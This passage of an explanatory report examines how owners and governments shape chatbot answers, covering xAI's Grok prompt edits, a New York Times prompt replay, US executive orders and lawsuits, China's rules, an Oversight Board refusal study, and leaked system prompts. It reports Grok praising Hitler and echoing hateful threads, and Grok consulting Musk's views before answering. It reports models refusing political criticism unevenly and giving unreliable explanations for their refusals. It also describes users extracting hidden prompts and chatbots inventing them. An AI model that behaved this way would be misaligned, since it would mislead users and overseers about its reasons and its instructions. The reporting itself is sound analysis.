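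A few days later xAI apologised and gave a different explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to an "upstream code path" had brought old, discarded instructions back into the X bot. Engineers then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which removal made the fault disappear. They blamed three instructions. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not to fear offending the politically correct, the second to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI said the three together led Grok to echo whatever hatred was already in a thread.

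The timing and Musk's remark about excessive compliance both fit xAI's explanation. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours, which would put its end at about 3 p.m. Pacific (6 p.m. Eastern) on July 8, and Czopek records that Grok began disowning its earlier posts around then. But xAI published no results from its ablations, and outsiders couldn't repeat them without the old code. The company also removed the public line on the same day, so outsiders can't tell from the timing which of the two changes ended the outburst.

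Even if xAI's account is entirely correct, it explains only part of the July record. The praise of Hitler looks like an accident, and nobody has shown that Musk or anyone else at xAI wanted it. But the faulty update can't explain why xAI had already added its two lines about media bias and political incorrectness. Somebody at xAI had also once written the discarded instruction about not fearing to offend. The revised prompt was partly similar. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* reports that it told Grok to avoid merely echoing consensus views and to assume bias both in the media and on X.

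### Grok 4 looks up its owner

Users of Grok 4 soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. *Grok* (Willison, 2025) describes how the programmer Simon Willison reproduced this at the first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts about it. The displayed reasoning included the sentence "Elon Musk's stance could provide context, given his influence", as quoted in the Daily Herald. Other users saw similar searches when they asked about abortion and immigration, but not when they asked about the best type of mango.

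The published system prompt contained no instruction to search for Musk's views. It instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties on contentious subjects. Willison's best guess was that the model had identified itself as Grok, xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, and had then treated Musk's views as a guide to its own. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) supports this guess, reporting that Grok gave longer answers from a range of sources when users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support.

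xAI's explanation was close to Willison's. When someone asked Grok 4 what it thought, the company said, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. On July 15 xAI added a line, which Willison (2025) reproduces, saying that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. Two days before, a comment in the prompt had said that relying on its developers' public statements was not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI.

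This is the only change in the summer record that plainly reduced the owner's influence, and xAI published the wording and the reason. It addressed a fault in which Grok's answers had moved toward a sponsor's views, apparently without anyone having told it to consult them. A match between a model's answers and its owner's opinions therefore doesn't prove that the owner asked for it. xAI could have trained the habit into the model, on purpose or not, but we can't check because it published no system card (the technical report that usually comes with a new model).

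### The New York Times replays the prompts

*How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (The New York Times, September 2025) is the most careful public measurement of these edits. The reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok through its API, each time with a different system prompt that xAI had previously used. They analysed thousands of responses, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025).

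By July 11, the updates had pushed the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. On about a third, mostly social issues such as abortion and discrimination, the answers had moved to the left. These are the Times's findings as they appear in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports the same split. (The Decoder puts the second result differently, saying that Grok "still leaned left" on social topics.)

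Grok's answers to individual questions changed a good deal. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the May 16 prompt declined to answer without neutral statistics, while with the July 6 prompt it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite" on July 8 and at two on July 11.

A replay isolates the effect of the prompt because everything else stays the same. The reporters couldn't have learned as much by comparing screenshots from May and July, since xAI might have changed the model, the search results or the filters in between. Let A(w, p) stand for the average slant of the answers when a model with weights w runs under prompt p. If both changed between May and July, the total change is

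A(w_July, p_July) − A(w_May, p_May)

and it splits into two parts:

[A(w_May, p_July) − A(w_May, p_May)] + [A(w_July, p_July) − A(w_May, p_July)]

The first bracket compares two prompts on the same weights, as a replay does. The second compares two sets of weights under the same prompt, which a replay on one model can't do. As an invented example, suppose answers in a replay average −10 under the May prompt and +2 under the July prompt, where positive means right-leaning. The new prompt accounts for 12 points. If the chatbot that people used in July averaged +5, the other 3 points came from retraining or some other part of the system.

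Replaying a prompt on later weights may also fail to reproduce what users saw, because the same prompt can affect one model strongly and another hardly at all. And a question sent through the API doesn't include the thread of posts that the X bot reads, which, according to xAI, set off the antisemitic replies.

The split between right and left also calls for some caution, because it could be chance. More than half of the 41 questions is at least 21, and about a third is roughly 14. If a coin toss decided the direction of each of those 35 answers, a split at least this uneven would come up about three times in ten. The pattern by subject and the size of changes like those above are better evidence than the count. The result does show that whoever wrote the prompts had imprecise control over the answers, because an owner who complains that his chatbot is too "woke" presumably didn't want its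 answers on discrimination to move left.

The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, which The Decoder calls "Unprompted Grok". Its answers were much more neutral, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. That is a fair description of the prompts, since people wrote them and xAI put them into use. The same result suggests that retraining hadn't by then moved the model far from its rivals on these 41 questions, but it can't show whether xAI had tried to move it.

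### What xAI told its annotators, and how it defends itself

There is some evidence that xAI tried to change Grok's answers. Business Insider obtained documents that xAI used to train its "AI tutors", the people who write and rate answers for post-training. Snoswell reports that xAI told tutors in these documents to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to the newsletter that covered the May incident, it also told them to avoid "social phobias" such as racism, antisemitism and Islamophobia. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports that it told them to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive subjects.

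Other passages in the documents said that Grok should not "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" and should avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. A developer could adopt those two rules whatever its politics, but the instruction about "woke ideology" is harder to defend as a correction. It names one side's ideas as the fault to look for, and raters who look for faults on one side will find more of them there. The documents contain only instructions, so they don't show how tutors applied them, how much the tutors' ratings counted in training or which answers changed as a result.

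Musk's defence is that the starting point was wrong. He has promised "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports his claim that the "woke mind virus" is tough to remove even from Grok, because the internet has so much woke content. In a July 2025 post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*, he added that the right "doesn't write very much". If training text leans left, a push to the right might bring a model closer to the truth.

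The premise is plausible, and tests by people with no stake in xAI have often found that chatbots lean left. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs*, an analysis by a company that sells AI testing tools, placed Grok 4 to the right of most rivals but still left of centre. It also found Grok harsher on Musk's companies than the other models it tested were, which suggests he doesn't control every answer. But a lean in the training text doesn't make any particular answer false. The argument would justify correcting answers that xAI can show to be wrong, but not telling a model in general to be less politically correct.

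In late February 2026 Musk promoted Grok 4.20, a new version, as "BASED", slang for unapologetically frank and usually right-wing. An xAI spokesperson called it "the only non-woke AI in existence" and said its answers were evidence-based, but the examples in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) fit that description badly. Asked for a yes or no on whether Trump had been right to authorise a strike on Iran, Grok answered "yes" and ChatGPT "no", while Claude and Gemini said the matter was too nuanced. Evidence can inform such a judgement but can't reduce it to a single word, and Grok's "yes" is no more neutral than ChatGPT's "no". The campaign does show that xAI advertises Grok's slant rather than hiding it from buyers.

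### Grok's politics up to the 2026 midterms

Since the summer of 2025, outsiders have had more evidence about Grok's answers than about the edits behind them. For example, Scarso and colleagues recorded a jump in Grok 4's web answers that autumn, but no one has confirmed the cause.

Conservatives also complained about Grok's answers. On the day of the November 2025 elections, PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025) reported that Grok had recommended a straight Democratic ticket in Virginia and a yes vote on a California redistricting measure that Republicans opposed. PJ Media is a partisan site and relied on its own test and on screenshots, though several people said they got the same result.

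A much larger test a year later came out the other way. On October 21, 2026, the research group Convovo asked two models through their APIs, with web search switched on, whom to vote for in 479 American congressional and governors' races. It told them to name one candidate and not to hedge, and it asked three times per race, making 1,437 answers from each model. 林承志 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked through the public data:

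| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a Democrat or a Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Favoured party's share of two-party choices | 91.7% Republican | 97.4% Democratic |
| Favoured party's share of all answers | 66% Republican | 75% Democratic |

The two reports don't show that xAI moved Grok from one party to the other within a year, because the elections, the wording and the versions all differed. The 2025 users also gave a chatbot sample ballots, while Convovo gave an API only the name of each race. Convovo found that both companies' consumer apps refused its question, so few ordinary users would have received such advice by asking that way. OpenAI, whose model was the more lopsided of the two, replied that API tests don't represent the experience of using ChatGPT.

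In a second round, Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 43. Search may therefore have strongly influenced Grok's Republican choices, but the cause is even harder to identify because Convovo changed both search access and the information in the question.

Convovo also noticed that each of its requests to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of input that the researchers could neither read nor remove, even though they had sent no system prompt. These tokens may only have been directions for using the search tool. But someone who used the Times's method today, replaying old prompts through this API, couldn't assume that the model had no other instructions, which the comparison with "Unprompted Grok" requires.

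### A lawsuit, a deleted phrase and advertising

The other companies have stated their aims and faced some outside pressure, but there is less evidence of particular edits. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political and social topics, and that it aimed to remove bias from its own models. It reported that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3, and showed a strong political lean half as often. Anyone can download the weights of both generations and compare their answers. But Llama 4 also had a different design and different training data, so a comparison can't show how much of any difference came from the work on bias.

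In the same month, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on ideological and political bias in its AI. Removing the false claim would be a correction by any standard, but the advisory role extends to the slant of the whole system. It gave someone with strong political views a say because he had a good legal claim on a different matter. Meta and Starbuck said in a joint statement that the company had made "tremendous strides" on accuracy and bias since they began talking. They identified no specific edit that resulted from his advice, so the settlement is evidence that he gained access to Meta, but not yet that he steered its AI.

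In January 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had removed a line about political bias from its policy paper on the American AI industry. An earlier draft included the aim that models be "politically unbiased by default". OpenAI said that it was streamlining the text and that other documents, including its Model Spec, already covered objectivity. The timing made people suspicious because critics of AI's supposed left-wing bias were then gaining influence in Washington. But deleting a line from a policy paper does not itself change a model's weights or prompt, and TechCrunch offered no evidence that ChatGPT's answers had changed.

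In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and said it would label the ads and keep them separate from the answers. Because OpenAI made the promise before the ads appeared, outsiders can judge any later change against it, but the announcement came with no independent test.

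Researchers could test the promise by comparing accounts with and without advertisements, since the announcement kept advertisements out of the more expensive plans. They would ask both kinds of account the same questions about competing products, starting before a company bought its first advertisement. If answers became more favorable to the advertiser only in the accounts that carried advertisements, the promise would look doubtful. The researchers would have to check that both kinds of account used the same model, and allow for any new web pages the advertiser had published in the meantime. The test would still miss a change that OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone, because the answers would shift in both kinds of account.

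## What have governments done to change what models say?

President Trump launched America.gov, the US government's chatbot, on September 29, 2026, as a single place to ask about federal services. It bases its answers on official government sources and runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A government that operates a chatbot can change its instructions, sources or filters without having to pressure the models' developers.

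For the next day and a half, the site gave conflicting answers on subjects where Trump disputes the official record. The timeline below draws on coverage by the Associated Press (Weissert, 2026, *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*), Axios (Lotz, 2026, *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*), The Straits Times, and a newsletter critical of Trump (Legum, 2026, *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*).

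| Eastern time | What the chatbot did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, morning | Answers that fraud did not change the 2020 result and that grocery prices have not fallen sharply | Weissert; Legum |
| During Trump's launch speech | Declines "political questions" about the 2020 election and about Trump's impeachments and convictions | Weissert |
| Afternoon | Refuses the question about grocery prices | Legum |
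| Evening | Answers such questions again | Legum |
| September 30, about 9:15 a.m. | Refuses an Axios reporter on the 2020 election, January 6 and Barack Obama's birthplace, while a colleague in Arkansas learns that Biden won | Lotz |
| September 30, hour unknown | Declines to analyse past elections, but rejects Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever | The Straits Times |
| September 30, about 4:45 p.m. | Answers the same Axios reporter on all three subjects | Lotz |

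The White House neither confirmed nor denied a change. It responded on the first day, after the CNN fact-checker Daniel Dale asked for comment, according to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026). In a statement to Axios, it promised updates to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". Fortune's headline for the Associated Press report credited the White House with silencing the chatbot, but the report itself states only that the site "began modifying its answers" at that point.

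Experts gave Axios several innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former deputy technology chief at the federal personnel office, suggested that the questions might fall near the model's threshold for refusing political questions, so that it answers or refuses by chance. Gemini and Grok may also respond to the same question differently, and America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours and reuses them.

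When a site stores and reuses a chatbot's answers, a chance refusal can look like policy. Suppose the chatbot refuses a borderline question one time in five. If ten people ask and each gets a fresh answer, about two of them will get a refusal. If the site stores the first answer and it is a refusal, all ten could get it. Screenshots of the same refusal from several people may therefore count as only one observation.

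Chance is a weaker explanation for the refusals on the first afternoon. They covered several unrelated questions, gave similar reasons and appeared within hours of the launch, which looks more like a new instruction or filter that somebody later relaxed. But reporters were looking for striking answers, and nobody appears to have asked the site the same question many times an hour. Axios asked the General Services Administration about the site's guardrails, but the agency did not immediately reply. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs a foundation that evaluates AI systems, told Axios that the cause could be probability, or guardrails that align the output with what the president or his party wants.

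The chatbot's reply to Axios described its job as answering questions about "official information", which includes both the electoral count and the government's grocery price figures. The refusals were mistakes by the site's own description, whatever caused them. The published evidence doesn't show whether anyone ordered them. If an official did, the refusals were steering, and restoring the answers was a correction.

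### Conditions on federal contracts

The federal government also tries to shape models through its purchasing. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", as quoted in Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*. The model should also put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.

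The second condition, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued guidance directing agencies to write both conditions into new contracts for language models and, where practicable, into existing ones. At a minimum, vendors must supply a use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the rules. An agency can ask for more information, including, as Chan notes, any "actions undertaken that would impact the factuality and grounding of LLM outputs", which is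 broad enough to cover an edit to a system prompt or a round of post-training. The order also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results, and tells the budget office to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A vendor that breaks the terms and fails to fix the breach can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the system.

Most of this evidence goes to the agency, not the public. If a vendor altered its model to win a contract, outsiders might see the model's answers change but never see the paperwork showing why.

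Supporters say the order corrects an existing slant. The order cites Gemini's pictures of historical figures, which were clearly wrong, and independent tests have often found that chatbots lean left. A government may also reasonably want its own staff to use accurate and even-handed tools. The order says that the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and vendors can still sell a different version to other customers.

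Critics answer that the order creates a slant by specifying in advance which side's ideas are the problem. Its only example of a dogma is DEI, which it describes as including concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers study both and disagree about how strong the effects are and how to measure them. A model that summarised this research fairly would satisfy the order's first condition, but an official could still decide that it broke the second. xAI's training documents for tutors had the same weakness because they included an instruction to look for "woke ideology". Since maintaining a separate version for the government costs money, a vendor may change the model for all its customers.

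The order's text is narrower than either side tends to suggest. The neutrality condition forbids only intentional judgements, so a developer need not remove a lean that came from the training data by accident. It also permits an ideological judgement that the user can see. In those respects it works mainly as a disclosure rule, and a developer could comply without changing any of its model's answers.

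America.gov's first answers suggest where officials' reading of the two conditions could cause trouble. Weissert reports that the site attributed recent warming largely to human greenhouse-gas emissions, citing federal science pages, whereas Trump has called climate change a "hoax". The site also called the Pentagon the headquarters of the Department of Defense, which Trump has tried to rebrand as the Department of War. Both answers meet the order's standard of truthfulness. If an official used that standard to make a vendor change the climate answer, the model would become less accurate.

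### Consumer law and the attorneys general

The FTC's proposed policy on undisclosed ideological distortion would apply a similar demand to the whole market, not just federal contractors. It follows from another Trump executive order, signed in December 2025, which told the agency to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the draft's examples include a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". To protect a company from liability, a disclosure might have to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect.

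The principle would apply equally to a company that secretly trained its model to deny climate change. But an agency chooses its cases and could pursue distortions on only one side. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) calls the FTC's premise speculative and repeats the criticism that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) objects that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth".

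Some state attorneys general have used existing consumer-protection laws to question particular chatbot answers. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after chatbots ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. He complained that three of six chatbots had put Trump last, suggested that this might deceive consumers, and demanded internal records about how the companies produce and adjust such answers.

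A ranking of presidents on antisemitism has no correct order to restore. People would first have to agree on how to weigh speeches, appointments, policy toward Israel and the conduct of supporters. A developer that moved Trump up the list because of the letter would be steering. It could defend refusing to rank any president if it treated questions about other politicians the same way, preferably under a rule it had adopted before the letter came.

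In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general from both parties wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", meaning answers that flatter users or feed their delusions. They asked for safeguards that included independent audits. The letter was pressure from officials with power to sue, but OpenAI had publicly forbidden such answers in its own rules months earlier. Reducing them would be a correction, even if a company did so because of the letter.

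### xAI against Colorado

A developer can also challenge a law in court before changing its model. Colorado passed a law in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, that required reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. xAI argued in its complaint that the law would make developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). The law firm Baker Botts (2026) summarises the free-speech claim as an objection to forced changes in Grok's training, fine-tuning, system prompts and outputs.

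xAI pointed to an exemption in the law. As the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) explains, the definition of discrimination left out differential treatment intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that Colorado was thereby approving some discrimination and banning the rest according to its own politics. The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24. The Justice Department objected both to this exemption and to the duty to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups. Its complaint predicted that businesses using AI systems would adjust them to remove any disparity, so that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

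The objection has some merit for hiring software. If an employer uses Grok to rank applicants and it places women below equally qualified men, fixing the ranking is a correction. If the men and women who apply have different qualifications on paper, and the employer adjusts the scores until equal shares of each group pass, the change serves a disputed value. A law that penalises disparities could encourage either change, and the penalties were up to $20,000 per violation.

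The claim about Grok's ordinary conversation is weaker. The 2024 law exempted chatbots that only give information or answer questions, as long as their use policy forbids discriminatory or harmful content and they play no substantial part in high-risk decisions. The law therefore mostly did not cover Grok's answers to questions about racial justice, although the condition about use policies puts mild pressure on content.

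No court has decided the merits of the case. On April 27 a judge suspended enforcement with both sides' agreement. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, which Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, describes as lighter and dropping some of developers' obligations. The 2024 law will never take effect, and the new one starts on January 1, 2027. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days of the state's final rules. Colorado can never enforce either law over violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days after the ruling. The docket showed no ruling as of mid-November.

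xAI got much of what it wanted, but its suit may not have caused the repeal. A working group that Polis had convened published a proposed amendment on March 17, more than three weeks before xAI sued. The repeal also didn't stop the FTC from using the Colorado law in July as its example of a state that "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". Consumer advocates dislike the replacement for the opposite reason. EPIC, a privacy group, points out that it exempts many of the industries likely to use such systems and gives individuals no right to sue.

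### China's rules

China's government states its demands publicly, before a service launches. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

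A February 2024 technical standard turned these duties into a test. The provider prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set has to include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything political and has to train the model to give answers that the assessors will accept.

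Refusal rates therefore capture only part of the effect. The earlier finding that models like DeepSeek refused about 33% of questions on subjects sensitive in China leaves out the questions they answered in an approved way. For example, a model might answer a question about the Communist Party's record with a fluent but one-sided account, and a study of refusals would count that as complying with the user's request.

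### Ten models and ten governments

In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study that covers both refusals and opinions. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust and had no role in the research. The study tested ten models from six developers, including two models from DeepSeek, in March 2026. It covered five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

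Each model received seven requests about four targets in each place, such as the president by name, the office, a ruling party or the government in general. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for a justification or satire involving violence. The researchers made every request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address, and got 13,524 usable responses out of 14,000. They reached the models through American cloud services with the optional content filters turned off, so the results reflect the models themselves more than the chatbots most people use.

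The models refused 14% of requests to criticize the permissive governments and 34% of requests to criticize the restrictive ones. For China the figure was 45%, according to Calvert. After allowing for differences among models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places as for permissive ones. The plausible range, 2.8 to 27, is wide partly because there were only ten places. The models refused to give an opinion equally often for both groups, at 41%. They refused nearly all requests involving violence.

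The average conceals large differences between models. These are the refusal rates for flyers and limericks in the eight models for which the Board's text gives both figures:

| Model | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
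| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all five requested flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. Some of its refusals stated that it never makes such material about any political leader, even though it made the flyers against Trump and Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy to a user in Australia, where those laws don't apply. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused.

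These refusals do not show that the restrictive governments asked for them. The DeepSeek models, whose developer answers to Chinese regulators, had about the same gap as Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, and a smaller one than Claude. Google's two models also differed completely from each other, though a demand from the Thai government to Google would presumably have applied to both, unless Google chose to act on it in only one.

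Taiwan is another difficulty for that theory. It protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't explain that, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so it had no Chinese licence to protect. The model may simply have learned to be wary of anything close to the dispute between Taiwan and China. (The Board's table of Taiwan results seems to have the Google and DeepSeek labels interchanged, since its figures match the text only if one swaps them. Read that way, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused 25% of the requests about Taiwan and 2.6% of those about the other four.)

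Concern for the user's safety could produce the same pattern without any request from a government. A protest flyer can get someone jailed in Saudi Arabia but not in Chile, and developers train models to avoid helping people do things that put them in danger. When models advised against protesting, they mentioned risk in 57% of their explanations for restrictive places and 12% for permissive ones. The models were also less willing to say that users should support restrictive governments, which would be surprising if those governments had shaped the answers.

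Pretraining data may contribute too. Text about Thailand's king includes many reports of people prosecuted for insulting him, as well as official praise, and a model can learn to be as cautious as that text's writers. Waight and colleagues, who traced Chinese state media in training data, said they had found no evidence of governments intentionally trying to influence chatbots' output, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026).

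The opinions that DeepSeek models express are better evidence of state influence than their refusals. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave 60 clear answers about China's authorities, and all 60 were favourable. DeepSeek-R1 was favourable in 84% of its answers about China and in 2% of those about Turkey, another restrictive country. Whenever either model gave a yes-or-no answer about protesting against Chinese authorities, it advised against protesting. These answers favour the government whose published rules DeepSeek must follow. But the data can't separate the effect of training that DeepSeek did to satisfy regulators from the effect of Chinese-language text, and the study didn't compare successive versions of a model to see when the pattern began.

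Records of government requests would help separate these causes. Google, Meta and X already publish figures on government requests to remove content. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose any government request that affects a model's training, testing or answers, and to tell users when a model refuses because of a legal restriction or government pressure.

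## What do published and leaked system prompts show?

Outsiders rarely see what an owner or a government asked for, but they can sometimes read the edit that followed. Edits to a system prompt are the easiest to read because the prompt is plain text, and ordinary software can mark every word added or deleted between two versions. Retraining, by contrast, changes billions of numbers that readers can't interpret.

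In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes a public archive that collects the prompts Anthropic publishes for Claude and shows what changed between each version and the last (a diff). An OpenAI model summarises the changes. Willison doesn't trust Claude to do this because the prompt text might influence its summary.

### Reading an edit

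On July 15, 2025, xAI made two changes to Grok 4's instructions in its public repository, a GitHub folder that keeps every earlier version of each file. One was an instruction not to take its opinions from Musk. The other, which Willison (2025) also reproduces, was prompted by a question about Grok's name.

xAI added an instruction for questions about Grok's own identity, behaviour or preferences. It told Grok that on these subjects "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that it should rely on what it already knew and avoid searching. The company later appended the words "even when asked".

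xAI said that Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and returned "MechaHitler" from a viral meme. That answer was wrong, and for that question the edit is a correction. But the instruction also covers Grok's behaviour. If a user had asked that week whether Grok had praised Hitler on X, the best evidence would have been in press reports, which are third-party sources. Read literally, the new line required Grok to distrust those reports and not look them up, even at the user's request. The edit therefore went further than the fault xAI described, in a way that happened to protect xAI. Loose drafting could explain that. Testing whether it mattered would mean putting such questions to Grok with and without the line, as The New York Times did with other edits.

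Deletions from a system prompt are easy to mistake for political steering. When Anthropic replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with 4.7 in April 2026, it removed a statement that Donald Trump is the current president. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) attributes the removal to the newer model's knowledge, which runs to January 2026 and made the statement unnecessary. Willison explains that the older model's knowledge was out of date and included Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, so without the statement it would deny that he was president.

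The same update let Claude decline to give a one-word answer about a contested issue or public figure. The wording applies equally to all sides. It may not have changed many answers, because it may describe what Claude mostly did anyway. In February, Claude had already called xAI's yes-or-no question about Iran too nuanced.

People also compare the dates of prompt changes with events outside the company. Anthropic added a long section against reproducing song lyrics to the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 within days of the news that two music publishers were suing the company over lyrics in its training data. Willison doubts that this was a coincidence, but he is inferring the motive from the dates.

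Anthropic has written about its dispute with the US government in a system prompt. Willison, in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, quotes a notice in the instructions for Claude Opus 5 about the export controls that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026. In the notice, Anthropic gives the dates and tells Claude to confirm the events without offering opinions and to refer users to Anthropic's statement for anything further. Claude's training did not cover these events, so supplying the dates is a correction. Referring users to one party's account of the dispute is less even-handed, although Anthropic also tells Claude to check for newer information when it can search. Because Anthropic published the text, outsiders can judge each instruction separately.

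### How prompts leak, and how to check a leak

Even when a company keeps a system prompt private, some chatbots repeat it when users ask, which is how people found Grok's line about Musk and Trump in February 2025. *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (Willison, 2025) cites a since-deleted post in which Babuschkin said xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

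Other prompts become public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's website exposed the instructions for a range of personas. The instructions for one persona included the sentence "You are a crazy conspiracist", and quoting it as part of Grok's general instructions would badly mislead people. Users can also find the instructions in some programs that run on their own computers by inspecting what those programs send.

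A chatbot can also invent a prompt. Its training data probably includes many real ones, and it can write another in the same style, complete with headings and rules. The supposed copy of Grok's altered prompt that circulated in May 2025 may have been invented this way.

Recovering the same text repeatedly is some evidence that the model didn't invent it, since an invented text would probably vary. When OpenAI launched a study mode for ChatGPT in July 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several ways and got the same result each time. OpenAI had also announced that study mode ran on custom instructions, so the instructions certainly existed. The evidence is stronger when several people recover the same text without having seen each other's results. But matching copies can still come from the wrong source. Willison points out that a user who seemed to have obtained the prompt of Grok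 4 Heavy, the most expensive version of Grok, may only have made it search the web and find the prompt of ordinary Grok 4.

Another check is whether the model behaves as the leaked text implies it should. In August 2025 Willison asked GPT-5 for the date through the API, without supplying a system prompt, and got the right answer. A model with fixed weights can't know today's date, so OpenAI must have inserted it. Another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted a hidden text that began with the date and set the length of answers at 3 out of 10. When Willison asked GPT-5 for its setting, it answered about 3 out of 10. He concluded that the leak was probably accurate, though he couldn't confirm it. His tests support those two lines, but they wouldn't have exposed an extra line about, for example, Taiwan.

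A text is more likely to be real if the company confirms it. Babuschkin confirmed the February instruction, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying "the system is working as it should" because users had been able to spot it. His confirmation establishes what the instruction was, but not who added it or why.

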